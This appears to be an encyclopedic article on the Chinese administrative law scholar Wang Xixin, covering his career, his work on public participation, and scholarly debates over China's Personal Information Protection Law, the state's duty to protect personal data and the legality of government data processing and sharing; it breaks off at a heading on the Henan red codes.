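# Wang Xixin on algorithmic administration and the legal regulation of AI in China

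## Wang Xixin's career, early work on public participation, and the law at issue

Wang Xixin (王锡锌, born 1968) is a Chinese scholar of administrative law, the body of law that governs what state agencies may do and how people can challenge them. He has spent most of his career at Peking University. Since about 2021, much of his writing has dealt with the state's large-scale collection of personal data and its growing use of software to do its work. He argues that the constitution obliges the state to protect personal information, that a government agency should have to pass a legality test before it processes such information, and that when data and algorithms move power from one office to another, legal controls should move with it. He came to these proposals from an earlier interest in how ordinary people get a say in what agencies decide.

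### Training and posts

Wang comes from Jing county in Anhui province. He took his first law degree in 1990 at Zhongnan University of Politics and Law, spent a year in a government legislative affairs office in Wuhan, then returned to Zhongnan to teach. Peking University Law School's *Professor Wang Xixin, Constitutional Law and Administrative Law* (2014) lists a master's degree from Peking University in 1996 and a doctorate in July 1999. Before finishing the doctorate, he spent a year in the United States, at Columbia from April 1998 and at Stanford in early 1999. Peking University hired him as a lecturer in July 1999. He was at Yale for a term in the autumn of 2001 and again as a visiting research fellow from August 2003. He has been a full professor at Peking University since 2007.

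Wang's year in the United States probably influenced what he did next. The United States has had a general statute on agency procedure since 1946, but China still had none in 1999. That July, Wang joined the expert group drafting a proposal for one, along with a research team on administrative legislation under the National People's Congress, China's legislature. He has stayed close to lawmaking and the courts since then. His Peking University profile, *WANG Xixin*, lists advisory work for the legislature of Hubei province, a past post as deputy chief judge of the administrative tribunal of the Supreme People's Court, and the editorship of the *Peking University Law Journal*. This work inside the state may help explain why his later proposals so often try to give a new government power a legal basis and limits, while a more distant critic might want to abolish it.

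### Participation and open government

On 15 December 2003 Wang spoke in Washington about public participation in Chinese policymaking. The Carnegie Endowment's notice for the talk, *Public Participation in China's Regulatory Process and Reform of Governance in China* (2003), linked the subject to a growing middle class that wanted a voice in government decisions. The talk was to cover the experiments under way, their problems, and the attempt to solve those problems with an Administrative Procedure Law. That year Wang and Zhang Yongle also published an article on experts, the public and the use of knowledge in rulemaking, and in 2007 Wang published a book on participation and the administrative process.

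Involving the public in rulemaking requires deciding what the public is there to contribute. When regulators set a limit on a food additive, for example, how many people fall ill at a given dose is a question of fact, which a toxicologist will answer better than the public. How much illness is worth accepting for cheaper food is a question of value, on which the toxicologist has no special standing. Having experts settle the facts and the public settle the values looks easy on paper.

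In practice, people disagree about which kind of question they face. Qi Jiangang (2009), in *风险认知模式及其行政法制之意蕴*, an article on risk perception and administrative law, cites a survey by the American psychologist Paul Slovic, who asked experts and lay people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Lay people ranked nuclear power first and X-rays twenty-fourth, while experts ranked nuclear power twentieth and X-rays seventh. If the lay ranking is a mistake about death rates, the remedy is better information. But it may instead reflect a dislike of dangers that people cannot see or did not choose, in which case there is no error for experts to correct. Qi allows for both possibilities, since he wants officials to cultivate a more rational public and to adjust their ratings of a risk for its qualitative features.

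Qi's other example is a May 2003 survey, taken during the SARS epidemic, in which 78.7% of respondents agreed that hospitals were the easiest place to catch the disease. Qi contrasts this with medical opinion that the chance of infection there was low and that SARS was far less deadly than influenza. But SARS killed nearly one in ten of the people known to have caught it, and hospitals were among the main places where it spread. On this question the public was closer to the truth than the experts, which is a reason to let lay people contest factual findings as well as state their preferences.

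Wang's own argument for public participation, at least by 2008, was based less on who holds relevant knowledge than on how to sustain reform. In *公众参与和中国法治变革的动力模式*, Wang (2008) found that the government had driven nearly all of the previous thirty years of Chinese legal reform from above. He thought this was reasonable at the start. But administrative law reform requires the government to limit itself, and a reform that depends on the will of the body it restrains is likely to lose momentum. Wang therefore wanted public pressure to drive reform alongside the government.

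He was writing at a hopeful moment. The State Council, China's central government, issued national Regulations on Open Government Information in April 2007, and they took effect on 1 May 2008. Speakers at a Brookings (2017) event described them as part of wider reforms that also brought public hearings and notice-and-comment procedures (an agency publishes a draft and invites responses) into lawmaking and policymaking across the country. Chen (2018) writes in *Circumventing Transparency* that such a disclosure law is valuable because it makes openness the rule and secrecy the exception. But Chen focuses on the exemptions outside the law that Chinese agencies have used to avoid both disclosure and review in court.

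Participation has a similar gap. In *行政机关如何回应公众意见*, a study of how agencies respond to public comments, Wang's Peking University colleague Shen Kui points out that regulations in force since 2002 require drafters of administrative rules to hear opinions. The drafters mostly choose whether to do this through a formal hearing, a panel of experts, a discussion meeting or a call for comments on the posted draft, and China has no settled system for what they must do with the responses. Shen compares this with the United States, where the statute requires only a concise statement of a rule's basis and purpose. American agencies nonetheless answer the important comments at length, because a court may otherwise strike the rule down as arbitrary. A Chinese plaintiff cannot sue over a regulation itself. The public pressure Wang hoped for therefore has little legal support while a rule is being drafted,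 and it still depends a good deal on officials' willingness to listen.

More recent official evidence is positive but inconclusive. *China sees progress in government transparency, public participation* (Li, 2025), an article in the state-run *China Daily*, describes a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences assessment of 48 central departments, 31 provincial-level governments, 293 cities and 120 counties. The assessors found notable progress in 2024, but they were reviewing disclosure practices, and a government can publish a great deal without changing its rules in response to public objections.

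### How Chinese law controls an agency

If a city transport bureau cancels a taxi driver's permit after repeated complaints, Chinese administrative law gives the driver several ways to challenge the decision.

He can ask whether the bureau had the power at all. Under the statutory authority principle (权责法定), an agency has only the powers and responsibilities that law gives it, even if exceeding them would serve a useful purpose. Administrative organisation law allocates these powers. Wang's (2025) article on how digital government changes this allocation, *数字行政与行政职权配置的变革逻辑*, describes the traditional method: the law marks out a territory, fixes jurisdiction over it, assigns posts, and has each level supervise the one below. The competent agency in the place where the conduct occurred is normally responsible for supervision and enforcement. So neither the tax office nor the next city's transport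 bureau can cancel the permit.

The driver can also object to the bureau's procedure. Zhang Qingbo (2025), in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应*, an article on the legal risks of digital regulation, lists the main procedural rights as notice, statement, defence and hearing. Under these rights, the bureau should tell the driver what it is considering and let him respond before it decides.

Proportionality requires a measure to be suitable for its purpose, necessary, and not excessive. Cancelling the permit may well be suitable, since a driver without one will generate no more complaints, but it is not necessary if a short suspension would work as well. Even a necessary measure is excessive if it harms the driver more than it benefits the public.

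Finally, the driver can take the bureau to court. Wang Guisong (2026), writing on time limits for suing in *行政诉讼起诉期限的体系革新*, distinguishes claims to annul a decision, claims for an order that the agency act, and claims for a declaration. Chinese courts accepted more than 330,000 first-instance administrative cases in 2025, up 13.9% from 2024, according to Supreme People's Court figures in gmt8press' *Supreme Court* (2026).

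All of this works best when one agency makes one decision that the driver can see. If the complaints came from another department's database and a vendor's software scored them, he may not know whose power to question.

### The Personal Information Protection Law

China's general data protection statute, the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), is much newer than these doctrines. Drafting began in 2018, and the National People's Congress Standing Committee passed the *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法* (2021) on 20 August 2021, after three readings, with effect from 1 November. Liu Junchen, who presented the first draft, said that China had 900 million internet users and more than three million apps, and that companies, institutions and even individuals were collecting, buying and selling personal data, often for commercial gain. The resulting law binds the state as well as the groups Liu named.

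The Personal Information Protection Law has 74 articles in eight chapters. The first chapter sets out general principles, and the second gives the rules for processing, with separate parts on sensitive information and on state organs. Later chapters cover transfers abroad, the rights of individuals, the duties of those who process data, the supervising authorities, and liability. "Processing" covers everything from collection to deletion. A "processor" is whoever decides the purpose and means of processing, which European law would call a controller. Article 6 requires a form of proportionality. Processing must have a clear and reasonable purpose, relate directly to that purpose, and use the method that affects the individual least.

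A handful of provisions carry most of the later argument.

- **Article 1** gives the law's aims as protecting rights and interests in personal information, regulating processing and promoting reasonable use, all "according to the Constitution", a phrase that legislators added at the third reading.
- **Article 11** commits the state to build a system of personal information protection, to prevent and punish infringements, and to draw companies, social organisations and the public into the work.
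- **Article 13** lists seven grounds for processing, of which consent is only the first; another is that the processing is necessary to perform a statutory duty, and on that ground nobody has to ask for consent.
- **Article 24** requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and lets a person demand an explanation of a decision with a major effect on their rights and refuse one made by automated means alone.
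- **Articles 33 to 37** apply the law to state organs, hold them to their legal powers and to what their duties require, oblige them to notify people with some exceptions, keep the data in China unless a security assessment clears its export, and extend the same rules to other bodies that law authorises to manage public affairs.

Articles 44 to 50 give individuals the right to know about and decide on the processing of their data, to consult and copy it, to have errors corrected, to have it deleted in listed cases, and to sue if a processor refuses a request. Anyone who processes sensitive data or uses personal information for automated decisions must assess the impact beforehand and keep the report for at least three years.

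The law penalizes companies and state organs differently. A company that commits a serious violation faces a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. If a state organ neglects its duties, its superior or a supervising department orders it to correct the failure, and the officials responsible face discipline. The supervisors are also part of the government. The national cyberspace authority coordinates, and ministries and local departments each oversee their own field. An individual can claim damages, and the processor then has to prove that it was not at fault. But Article 13 lets agencies do much of their work without consent, so the law's effect on them depends a good deal on how strictly courts and superiors interpret "statutory duty" and "necessary".

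### Wang's main writings on data and algorithms

Wang was not alone in turning to these questions. Ma Huaide and Li Ce (2022), in *关照时代命题的行政法学*, a review of the previous year's scholarship, counted digital government and personal information protection among the main subjects of Chinese administrative law in 2021. His principal articles since then are these:

- **2021:** *个人信息国家保护义务及展开*, on the state's duty to protect personal information.
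- **2021:** *国家保护视野中的个人信息权利束*, on the bundle of personal information rights.
- **2022:** *行政机关处理个人信息活动的合法性分析框架*, on the legality of processing by government agencies.
- **2022:** *数治与法治*, on holding digital administration to the rule of law.
- **2023:** *数字行政的法治逻辑及风险*, on the legal logic and risks of digital administration.
- **2024:** *政务数据汇集的风险及其法律控制*, on the pooling of government data.
- **2025:** *数字行政与行政职权配置的变革逻辑*, on the way data and algorithms redistribute power among agencies.

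## The state's duty to protect personal information

The Personal Information Protection Law gives people rights over the processing of their data but does not specify what kind of rights these are. Article 1 refers to "rights and interests in personal information", while the Civil Code provides only that the law protects such information. Zhang Xiang (2022), a constitutional lawyer at Peking University, points out in *个人信息权的宪法（学）证成* that this wording supports more than one reading. Many civil lawyers interpret it as referring to a private right, related to ownership or to the right to one's own name. Wang thinks this is the wrong starting point. In his view, people have a claim to protection, which the state owes them, and the rights to consult, correct and delete their data are some of the means by which the state provides it.

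### The case against private control

Some versions of the private-right view are very strong. According to Zhang Xiang, the civil lawyer Wang Liming holds that people have exclusive control over their information, so anyone who collects or uses it needs their consent in principle. Yang Lixin calls this an absolute right, meaning that it binds everyone. Wang Cheng (2021), in *个人信息民法保护的模式选择*, argues more modestly that a right to personal information fits the Civil Code's existing system of personality rights.

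In the abstract of *个人信息权益的三层构造及保护机制* (2021), an article on the three layers of personal information interests, Wang Xixin argues that personal information law exists to manage the risks of processing and to prevent or remedy the harm it can do, not to secure control over information. In the abstract of *The Bundle of Personal Information Rights from the Perspective of State Protection*, he adds that civil lawyers have partly misread the bundle by treating it as a private right of autonomy and control.

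Part of Wang's reason is the imbalance between people and those who process their data, which he calls an asymmetric power structure. He describes what the large platforms hold as "data power". Zhang Xiang agrees with him here, arguing that people usually have to go without the service if they refuse consent, and that they can rarely judge what a company will learn by combining their data. Suppose a woman consents to a fitness app recording each of her runs. Most of the risk comes from the accumulated record, because one route reveals little, but two years of routes show where she lives, when she is out and perhaps when she was ill.

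This is a good argument against exclusive control but a weaker one against private rights in general. Han Siyang (2023), in *个人信息保护中的主观公权利*, an article on individual rights in public law, replies that any right can have limits. When the German Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right of informational self-determination in its 1983 census judgment, it also held that the public interest could restrict that right. A civil lawyer can therefore drop the claim to exclusive control and still argue for a private right to personal information.

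### The constitutional argument

In a 2021 article in the *Tsinghua Law Journal*, Wang and Peng Chun proposed a different constitutional foundation, a fundamental right to have personal information protected. According to Zhang Xiang, they based it on Article 38 of the constitution, which makes the personal dignity of citizens inviolable. Zhang accepts Article 38 as a basis and explains the link to dignity. Processing personal information identifies people so that others can study them and make decisions about them, and a person known to others only as a data record risks becoming an object of those decisions.

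Their article appeared in the journal's third issue of the year, before legislators put "according to the Constitution" into Article 1 of the statute that August. The phrase supported the article's argument. The legislature's Constitution and Law Committee justified it by citing three constitutional provisions: Article 33, under which the state respects and safeguards human rights; Article 38, on dignity; and Article 40, which protects the freedom and secrecy of correspondence. Wang Qinghua (2022) notes in *个人信息权的体系化解释* that the earlier Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law do not contain the phrase.

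The phrase affects how the Personal Information Protection Law relates to the Civil Code. If the law were a branch of civil law, judges would naturally interpret it through the Code. Wang Qinghua argues that the law has its own constitutional basis and should prevail where the two differ. They define personal information differently. The Code covers information that can identify a person, alone or in combination with other information, while the Personal Information Protection Law more broadly covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

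But the phrase does not prove Wang and Peng right. The committee named three constitutional provisions without choosing among them, and Zhang Xiang takes this as a sign that legislators were unsure which fundamental right they were protecting.

The right that Wang and Peng propose also differs from a right to personal information. If the runner had a right to her routes, the routes would be its object and she could in principle forbid others to use them. A right to have them protected is directed at the state, which must provide rules, supervisors and procedures. In *捍卫权利模式*, Zhu Zhen (2022), a legal theorist at Jilin University who criticizes the idea, calls the right to protection an indirect right because it obliges the state to protect the information but leaves the form of protection open.

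There is a parallel in European law. In the abstract of *欧盟法上的个人数据受保护权研究* (2021), a study of EU court judgments from 2010 to 2020, Cai Peiru distinguishes the right to privacy, which requires the state to stay out of a private sphere, from the right to data protection, which depends mainly on the state to set rules for processing, supervise processors and provide remedies. Cai recommends a similar distinction for China and would treat the individual rights in the Personal Information Protection Law as procedural.

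### Refraining and protecting

Wang Xixin developed his account of this duty in *个人信息国家保护义务及展开*, published in *China Legal Science* in 2021. Wang Qinghua cites the article for the point that individual rights against platforms are not enough, so the state has to step into the relationship. According to Han, administrative lawyers who start from the state's duty usually distinguish two roles: as a processor, the state has a negative duty not to interfere wrongly with people's information, and as a regulator, it has a positive duty to protect that information against others.

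Both sides of this duty come from a German theory of fundamental rights. A fundamental right is first a defence that a person can raise against the state. It also expresses a value that the state must uphold throughout the legal system, including between private parties. The positive duty therefore involves the person at risk, the company that creates the risk, and the state, which must protect one from the other. Zhang Xiang writes that, on this theory, the legislature was already performing its duty when it passed the Personal Information Protection Law. The law's supervisors and its reversed burden of proof in damages claims are part of the same protection.

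When the state protects one party, it usually restricts another. Zhang Xiang argues that platforms also have constitutional claims, to property in the data they have assembled and to freedom in running their business. So even though the state has a duty to protect the runner, it needs a legal basis for intervening on her behalf, and its measures have to be proportionate.

The German theory also fits China imperfectly. *基本权利保护义务关系结构的型变* (2025), a paper on the structure of protective duties, notes that Article 33 resembles the German requirement that the state respect and protect human dignity. But China's constitution includes social rights and Germany's does not, so the paper questions whether Chinese lawyers should attach protective duties only to liberties. This matters for Wang's proposal because a right that depends on regulators and complaint procedures has much in common with a social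 right, in that it has little effect until the state sets them up.

### Three layers of interests

In his three-layer article, Wang sorts the interests that the law protects and assigns a type of remedy to each. In the abstract, he divides the constitutional layer into four interests centred on dignity: personal autonomy, tranquillity of life, fair treatment and information security. Each corresponds to a type of risk. A company may threaten autonomy, for example, by using a profile to steer someone's choices. Sales calls every evening disturb tranquillity, and a shopping site that secretly charges loyal customers more treats them unfairly. Leaving a database open puts information security at risk, even if nobody has copied the data yet.

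The civil layer contains privacy, reputation and related private rights, and mainly concerns actual damage. The administrative layer contains the rights people have while their data is being processed. Wang regards these rights as part of a legal order constructed by the state, and expects public supervisors to shape and guarantee them.

Public supervision should therefore be the main means of controlling risk and protecting dignity, and civil liability should begin when someone suffers actual damage to a private right. This approach is attractive in the case of the open database because a person whose record is in it may have no loss to prove in court, while a regulator can order the company to secure the database before a thief finds it.

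The constitutional and civil layers overlap more than this division of labour suggests. The Civil Code's definition of privacy includes the tranquillity of private life, so the evening sales calls harm both a constitutional and a civil interest. Wang can still say that both remedies apply, but then whether the case belongs with a regulator or a court depends on whether the harm has already occurred, not on the type of interest.

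The bundle of rights belongs mainly to the administrative layer. In the abstract of the bundle article, Wang describes it as a tool that the state gives people to check those who process their data, and as part of the state's strategy for regulating those processors. A regulator cannot inspect every database, so users who can ask what a company holds on them will find errors and excesses that the regulator would miss. Wang wants the bundle to help people know what is happening, take part and negotiate, and to divide rights and duties reasonably between them and the companies. *个人信息权的内涵、逻辑与体系建构*, an article on the structure of personal information rights, similarly treats the rights in the statute's fourth chapter as procedural ones that apply only within a processing relationship.

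### When an app refuses to delete

Suppose the runner now closes her account, withdraws her consent and asks the company to delete her routes, but the company refuses. The dispute is realistic because, as Wang Qinghua notes, closing an account may only hide a user from other people while the data stay in the company's database. Article 47 of the Personal Information Protection Law lists withdrawn consent as a ground for deletion, so assume that she is entitled to deletion and that no other law requires the company to keep the routes.

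On the private-right reading, the company is infringing a right that belongs to her. She can ask a civil court to order the deletion, without showing that the refusal has harmed her. She may also complain to a regulator, but her right does not depend on what the regulator does.

On Wang's reading, the company has broken a rule that the state made to control risk, and her natural first step is to complain to the department that supervises the app. That department can order a correction or impose a fine. It can also find out whether the company treats every departing user this way, which she would find hard to do alone. If the routes later leak and reveal her address, she has a privacy claim for the damage.

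Article 50 gives her more than the strictest version of Wang's scheme would. It requires the company to provide a convenient way to make requests and to explain any refusal. Under its second paragraph, she can sue over a refusal without having suffered damage or first complained to a regulator. Wang Qinghua reads this right to sue as a remedy that people can use without relying on another statute, though they still need the Civil Code's general rules when they claim for a civil wrong. It remains unclear what counts as a refusal, which could matter if the company never answers.

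The private-right reading therefore predicts the statute better on access to court, but that does not mean she owns the routes. Her right to deletion applies only against those who process her data and only on the grounds the law lists, and a legislature can let people sue to enforce a procedural right. Wang can accommodate Article 50 by separating orders to comply from compensation, since only compensation requires damage. His article leaves room for this, because in a passage that Han quotes, he wants legislation to give individuals rights so that "state protection and individual participation" work together.

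Huang Zhijie (2024), also at Peking University, has since proposed a way to combine the two routes. According to the abstract of *违法处理个人信息行政责任与民事责任的衔接*, Huang would use incentives and information to steer people to the regulator first, so that a later civil suit can build on the regulator's findings. People could still go straight to court, in which case the regulator and the judge would exchange information. Huang would limit civil liability to restoring and remedying people's civil interests, much as Wang does. The proposal fits Article 50 better than a rule requiring everyone to complain to the regulator first.

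Relying on the regulator also has a weakness, since the regulator may do nothing. Han reports that the Supreme People's Procuratorate, China's highest prosecuting body, published 11 model public-interest cases on personal information, and that prosecutors had brought five of them against agencies that failed in their duty to protect it. Prosecutors choose model cases to make a point, so the five cases don't show how often regulators fail, but they do show that prosecutors saw a problem.

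The runner might be able to sue a regulator that ignored her. A 2018 judicial interpretation gives standing to people who complain to an agency to protect their own interests, although Han notes that courts do not always accept such plaintiffs. Han would let people demand action from a regulator only where the provision they rely on protects a public interest as well as a private one. The right to move data to another service qualifies because it also promotes competition. An ordinary dispute over one runner's routes might not qualify, which would leave her with only her civil suit.

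### Li Haiping's objections

Li Haiping criticises the state-duty theory with arguments from constitutional law. The abstract of *个人信息国家保护义务理论的反思与重塑* criticises the theory that personal information falls under a fundamental right and that the state's duty to protect it is the foundation of the legal system. The abstract does not name Wang, but the theory is recognisably his.

Li first objects that the theory misplaces the relationship between objective law and subjective right. Objective law binds the state whether or not anyone can enforce it, while a subjective right is a claim that a particular person holds. If the duty to protect is only objective law, the runner benefits when the regulator acts but has no claim when it does not. Li would recognise the positive side of the fundamental right as a subjective right too. This objection seems sound, and the five prosecutions show why it matters.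 But its practical effect is limited because Chinese courts cannot apply the constitution directly. Even under Li's version, the runner would need a statute that lets her sue.

Li's second complaint is about Wang's claim that the fundamental right has "indirect validity" against private companies, which Li thinks confuses validity (效力) with effect (效果). A smoking ban that the state passes to protect public health affects restaurant owners, but that does not mean the constitutional interest in health binds them. Likewise, the state's duty may affect a company without the fundamental right binding it. The distinction is correct, but Wang could adopt it by changing his terms, without changing his recommendations.

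Li also argues that the theory cannot explain why private companies owe duties under public law. The simplest answer, that the legislature imposed the duties by statute to protect people, explains their source but not why private companies should bear them. Wang's concept of "data power" offers a justification for large platforms, but it works less well for a small shop with a customer list, which the same statute also binds. Li would extend the reach of the fundamental right to some extent. In an earlier article, which Wang Qinghua cites, Li argued that fundamental rights can directly bind private bodies that hold social power, an argument that also fits large platforms better than small shops.

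Another objection is that the theory does not use the general human rights clause in Article 33. Lu Zhenhao (2024) makes a similar point in the abstract of *作为人权的个人信息权益*. Zhang Xiang considers Article 33 too abstract to guide decisions without a more specific provision. This is true of the detailed rules, but the words "respects and safeguards" express the negative and positive sides of the state's duty more plainly than anything in Article 38, so a theory of that duty has good reason to use them.

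Wang does not appear to have replied to Li.

### Whether people need a stronger right

Zhu Zhen defends rights on more general grounds, drawing on the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. Feinberg imagined a world much like ours but without rights, where people might treat each other well but nobody could demand anything as their due. He thought its inhabitants would lack an important basis for self-respect. Zhu sees the same defect in a right to protection, because its holder has no control over anyone else's duty and must wait for the legislature to write rules and for officials to enforce them.

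Zhu concedes a good deal to Wang's side. He does not want exclusive control, accepts that the statute should consist mostly of duties and prohibitions, and warns that treating data as property could encourage people to sell their privacy. He also does not think that rights always protect people more strongly than duties do. Article 50 lets the runner demand deletion in court, so she is not in Feinberg's world without rights, whatever theory explains her claim.

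The disagreement matters more in practice when the statute does not cover a case. Zhu argues that a general right can generate duties that no legislator foresaw. If the company deletes the routes but keeps a prediction about her health that it drew from them, a court could derive a new duty from a general right to personal information. If the rights are only tools that the state has provided, the court has less reason to add a duty. Zhu's argument is stronger here, at least in a legal system whose judges are willing to derive new duties from general rights.

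Generative AI makes the choice harder. In the abstract of *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究* (2024), which covers personal information in training data, Zhang Xinbao wants people to keep their rights but accepts that technical realities limit how far they can use them, and he concludes that administrative supervision should lead. Ye Xiongbiao, in the abstract of *生成式人工智能背景下的个人信息保护* (2025), likewise wants rules built around risk prevention and backed by the state's coercive power. Neither abstract discusses Wang, but both come close to his position. Relying on supervision could also leave injured people without compensation if the regulator's requirements were too lax, because Zhang Xinbao would let a provider show that it was not at fault by showing that it met them.

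Zhang Xiang is closer to Wang than Zhu is, and also wants to base protection on the constitution rather than civil law. But he wants a fundamental right to personal information, which he treats as a bundle of constitutional rights, chiefly dignity and the secrecy of correspondence, with room for equality or property where processing affects them. Wang's bundle consists of statutory powers such as copying and deletion. Under Zhang Xiang's approach, the runner's private messages would come under Article 40, which allows only certain state organs to inspect correspondence, and only for state security or criminal investigation. Her routes would come under Article 38, where the standard is less settled. A single right to protection could obscure this difference in standards.

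Zhang Xiang argues that the right exists for the free development of personality and serves first as a defence against the state. He thinks the Personal Information Protection Law fails as such a defence, because it provides only for internal correction and discipline when a state organ breaks the rules. His criticism is too severe if Wang Qinghua is right that a suit under Article 50 becomes an administrative case when the processor is a state organ. Even so, a person who wants a government bureau to delete her data has a harder case than the runner. The bureau may never have needed her consent, in which case withdrawing it would achieve nothing and she would have to show that the bureau had no legal power to hold the data.

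## When a government agency may process personal information

When the Personal Information Protection Law allows an agency to process personal information without consent, whether the processing is lawful depends on the agency's powers and how it uses them. Wang's 2022 article in the *Journal of Comparative Law* proposed a framework for judging this.

### Why consent does little work

Zhao Hong (2022), a public law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, defends the exemption in *告知同意在政府履职行为中的适用与限制*, an article on notice and consent in government work. Zhao argues that individual control sometimes has to yield to the public interest. Asking for consent can also be impractical, since a tax inspector who had to ask permission would give the taxpayer time to destroy the accounts. And consent is meaningful only if a person can refuse it and later withdraw it, which is rarely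 possible when the agency asking for it decides on her permit or pension.

This imbalance of power is the best reason for not relying on consent, because a signed form can make a compulsory demand look voluntary. Liu Shaoyu (2023), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, warns in *数字政府建设中个人信息保护的风险规制路径* that consent to government processing may even be used to abuse power over data. Liu would keep consent for public services, where people can sometimes decide for themselves whether to accept a risk. Zhao goes further and thinks agencies should seek consent wherever they can, as the safest course. But if an agency would process the data anyway, asking for consent misleads people into thinking they could prevent it by refusing.

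When consent does not limit what agencies can do, other rules must, but the law has few written for agencies. The same statute covers companies and state organs, and only five of its articles deal specifically with the state. Liu cites Wang's 2022 article for the description of this arrangement as "symbolic legislation" (象征性立法), and complains that the common rules are modeled on private companies.

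### Five questions for an agency

A court or a superior could test an agency's processing by checking, in order, its legal authority, purpose, necessity, procedure and remedies. This order follows the articles of the statute rather than a list of Wang's own. For example, a city housing bureau that decides who may rent a subsidised flat might want applicants' income and property records, and might also want to scan tenants' faces at the door to catch illegal subletting.

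The bureau first needs legal authority. Article 34 requires state organs to keep to the powers and procedures set by "laws and administrative regulations", meaning statutes of the national legislature and regulations of the State Council. A city's work plan is neither. This could matter a great deal in practice, since Yu Lingyun (2022) observes in *数字政府的法治建构*, an article on the legal construction of digital government, that central and local governments have driven digitisation through plans, opinions and work schemes, and that the technology has developed much faster than the rules. The bureau could reply that a statute gives it the task of allocating flats and the plan only settles how to do it. Article 34 does not specify whether the power to process data must be explicit.

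Zhao would at least require the bureau to identify a duty, because being a government body is not enough. The same reasoning extends the exemption to some private businesses, such as banks, which must check their customers under anti-money-laundering rules, and hotels, which must register their guests.

The bureau's purpose must also be clear enough to satisfy Article 6. Zhao points out that "the public interest" sets almost no limits if left abstract, and therefore wants agencies to explain which public interest they are serving. Zhao also recommends the European practice of fixing the purpose by the time data is collected and describing it in enough detail that everyone involved understands it the same way. "Checking whether a household earns less than the limit for a subsidised flat" would meet this standard, but "improving urban governance" would not.

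The case is harder when the bureau later finds another use for the records. European law allows some further uses that are compatible with the original purpose. Zhao reads the Chinese statute as stricter, requiring even an agency to get fresh consent for any new purpose. The text doesn't adequately support this reading. Article 14 requires fresh consent when the purpose of processing *based on consent* changes, and the bureau never relied on consent. It could argue that the new use serves another statutory duty and so has its own legal ground.

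Necessity is where the statute is vaguest. Articles 13 and 34 both limit an agency to what is "necessary" for its statutory duty, and neither defines the word. Zhao's article makes some progress by separating easy cases from hard ones:

- **A law expressly provides for the data.** Applicants for an identity card must register their fingerprints, so there is nothing left to argue about.
- **The duty is impossible without the data.** Police may stop and question suspects, and they cannot do so without collecting information, so the power to question includes the power to collect.
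- **The data are one option among several.** Zhao puts facial recognition and the health codes of the Covid-19 pandemic here, and would decide such cases by looking at proportionality, purpose and the setting in which the agency uses the data.

Zhao adopts a "least sufficient" standard for the amount of data collected, under which an item is necessary only if the agency could not do its job without it. The housing bureau needs income records because it cannot apply an income limit without them. It probably does not need the face scans, since inspections could also catch subletting. But inspections cost money, and an agency with enough staff could do without almost any particular item of data. Whether an item is "necessary" therefore depends on how much expense and delay an agency must accept to spare people's privacy, which the statute does not specify.

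Face scans are also sensitive information, for which Article 28 requires a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and strict protection. Zhao argues that the law's special consent requirement for such data should apply equally to agencies. The text of the law goes against this argument, because the last paragraph of Article 13 waives consent for statutory duties even where other articles require it. Article 26 sets a firmer limit: images from cameras in public places may be used only for public security, unless the person gives separate consent.

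Even when the housing bureau does not need consent, Articles 17 and 35 normally require it to tell applicants who is processing their data, why, how, and for how long. The exceptions are where the law requires secrecy or makes notice unnecessary, and where notice would impede the bureau's work. Zhao accepts the last exception for tax inspections but notes that the agency itself decides whether notice would impede its work, and that the law controls this decision rather loosely. The housing bureau cannot rely on that exception, because its applicants have good reason to cooperate. It should also assess the impact of the face scans in advance under Article 55, which Liu thinks applies to agencies even though it seems to have been drafted for companies.

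If the bureau gets any of this wrong, Article 68 leaves correction and discipline to the government itself. An applicant rejected because of a mistaken income record can also demand its correction under Article 46 and sue if the bureau refuses. Han argues that people who deal directly with an agency should be able to rely on constitutional rights and parts of the statute for procedural and substantive protection. That would help the rejected applicant, who knows about the decision, but a person whose record another department consulted without telling her may never learn that she has something to challenge.

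### Pooling data across departments

This happens more easily once agencies pool their data on shared platforms. Wang calls this practice data aggregation (数据汇集) and examined its risks and legal control in a 2024 article. Pooling means that a family applying for a flat and a school place need not submit the same papers twice. It has also become official policy. Liu describes the governing principle as sharing by default and withholding by exception, which conflicts with the rule that data collected for one purpose should serve only that purpose.

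In the abstract of his 2025 article, Wang is concerned that pooling records blurs the division of powers between departments. The people in those records face more immediate risks. If a family gave its income figures to get a flat, another department may use them for a decision the family did not expect. Any error in the figures can also be passed from one department to another. Liu adds that merging datasets makes it easier to identify people in records that seemed anonymous.

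Pooling data also creates a more attractive target for thieves. Xu Chunxue and Ma Ying, of the State Information Center, compare two designs in *数字政府建设背景下政务数据共享服务运营模式* (2023), a paper on running government data-sharing services. In the first, departments copy their data into a central store, which concentrates the security risk. In the second, each department keeps its own data and a common system connects them, but requests are slow and the service is poor. The choice of design therefore affects how much a single leak can expose, but it does little to prevent misuse by officials who have permission to see the data.

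The Personal Information Protection Law already contains some controls on data sharing between agencies. Under Article 23, a processor that passes data to another must tell people who the recipient is and what it will do with the data, and the recipient must stay within those limits. Article 55 requires an impact assessment before the transfer. Where several bodies jointly decide how to use the data, Article 20 lets a person assert her rights against any of them. Since Article 34 applies to every state organ, each department that draws on shared data should need its own legal authority and its own reason for needing the data. The housing bureau's right to hold income figures, for example, does not mean that the traffic police may read them. Wang Mingmin's 2024 article on personal information in automated administration, *自动化行政中的个人信息治理*, likewise treats necessity for a statutory duty as the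 legal basis for processing government data.

Wang Xixin has also looked for a control outside the government. Liu cites Wang's 2022 article *数治与法治* for the idea of involving affected people through public trusts and data cooperatives, whose trustees or members would help decide how others use the data. This continues Wang's earlier interest in public participation. This approach seems better suited to releasing data for research or business than to enforcement, since people could join a cooperative to avoid taxes if it could refuse to share their data with the tax office.

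National policy has since moved towards more orderly data sharing. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *New Rules Advance Data-Based Governance System*, the general offices of the Party and State Council issued a joint opinion in September 2024 calling for better, uniformly managed catalogues of government data. The State Council's Regulations on Government Data Sharing then took effect on 1 August 2025. They classify data by whether departments share it freely, conditionally or not at all. A department requesting data must state its legal basis and intended use. The regulations also discourage agencies from collecting data again when they can obtain it through sharing.

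The regulations partly address the concerns about authority and purpose, because a department must write down why it wants a record, and a superior or a court can check that reason. They do less to address the concern about necessity, because the departments requesting and supplying the record both work for a government that wants data to circulate, and the family whose income is at issue takes no part in the exchange.

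### The Henan red codes

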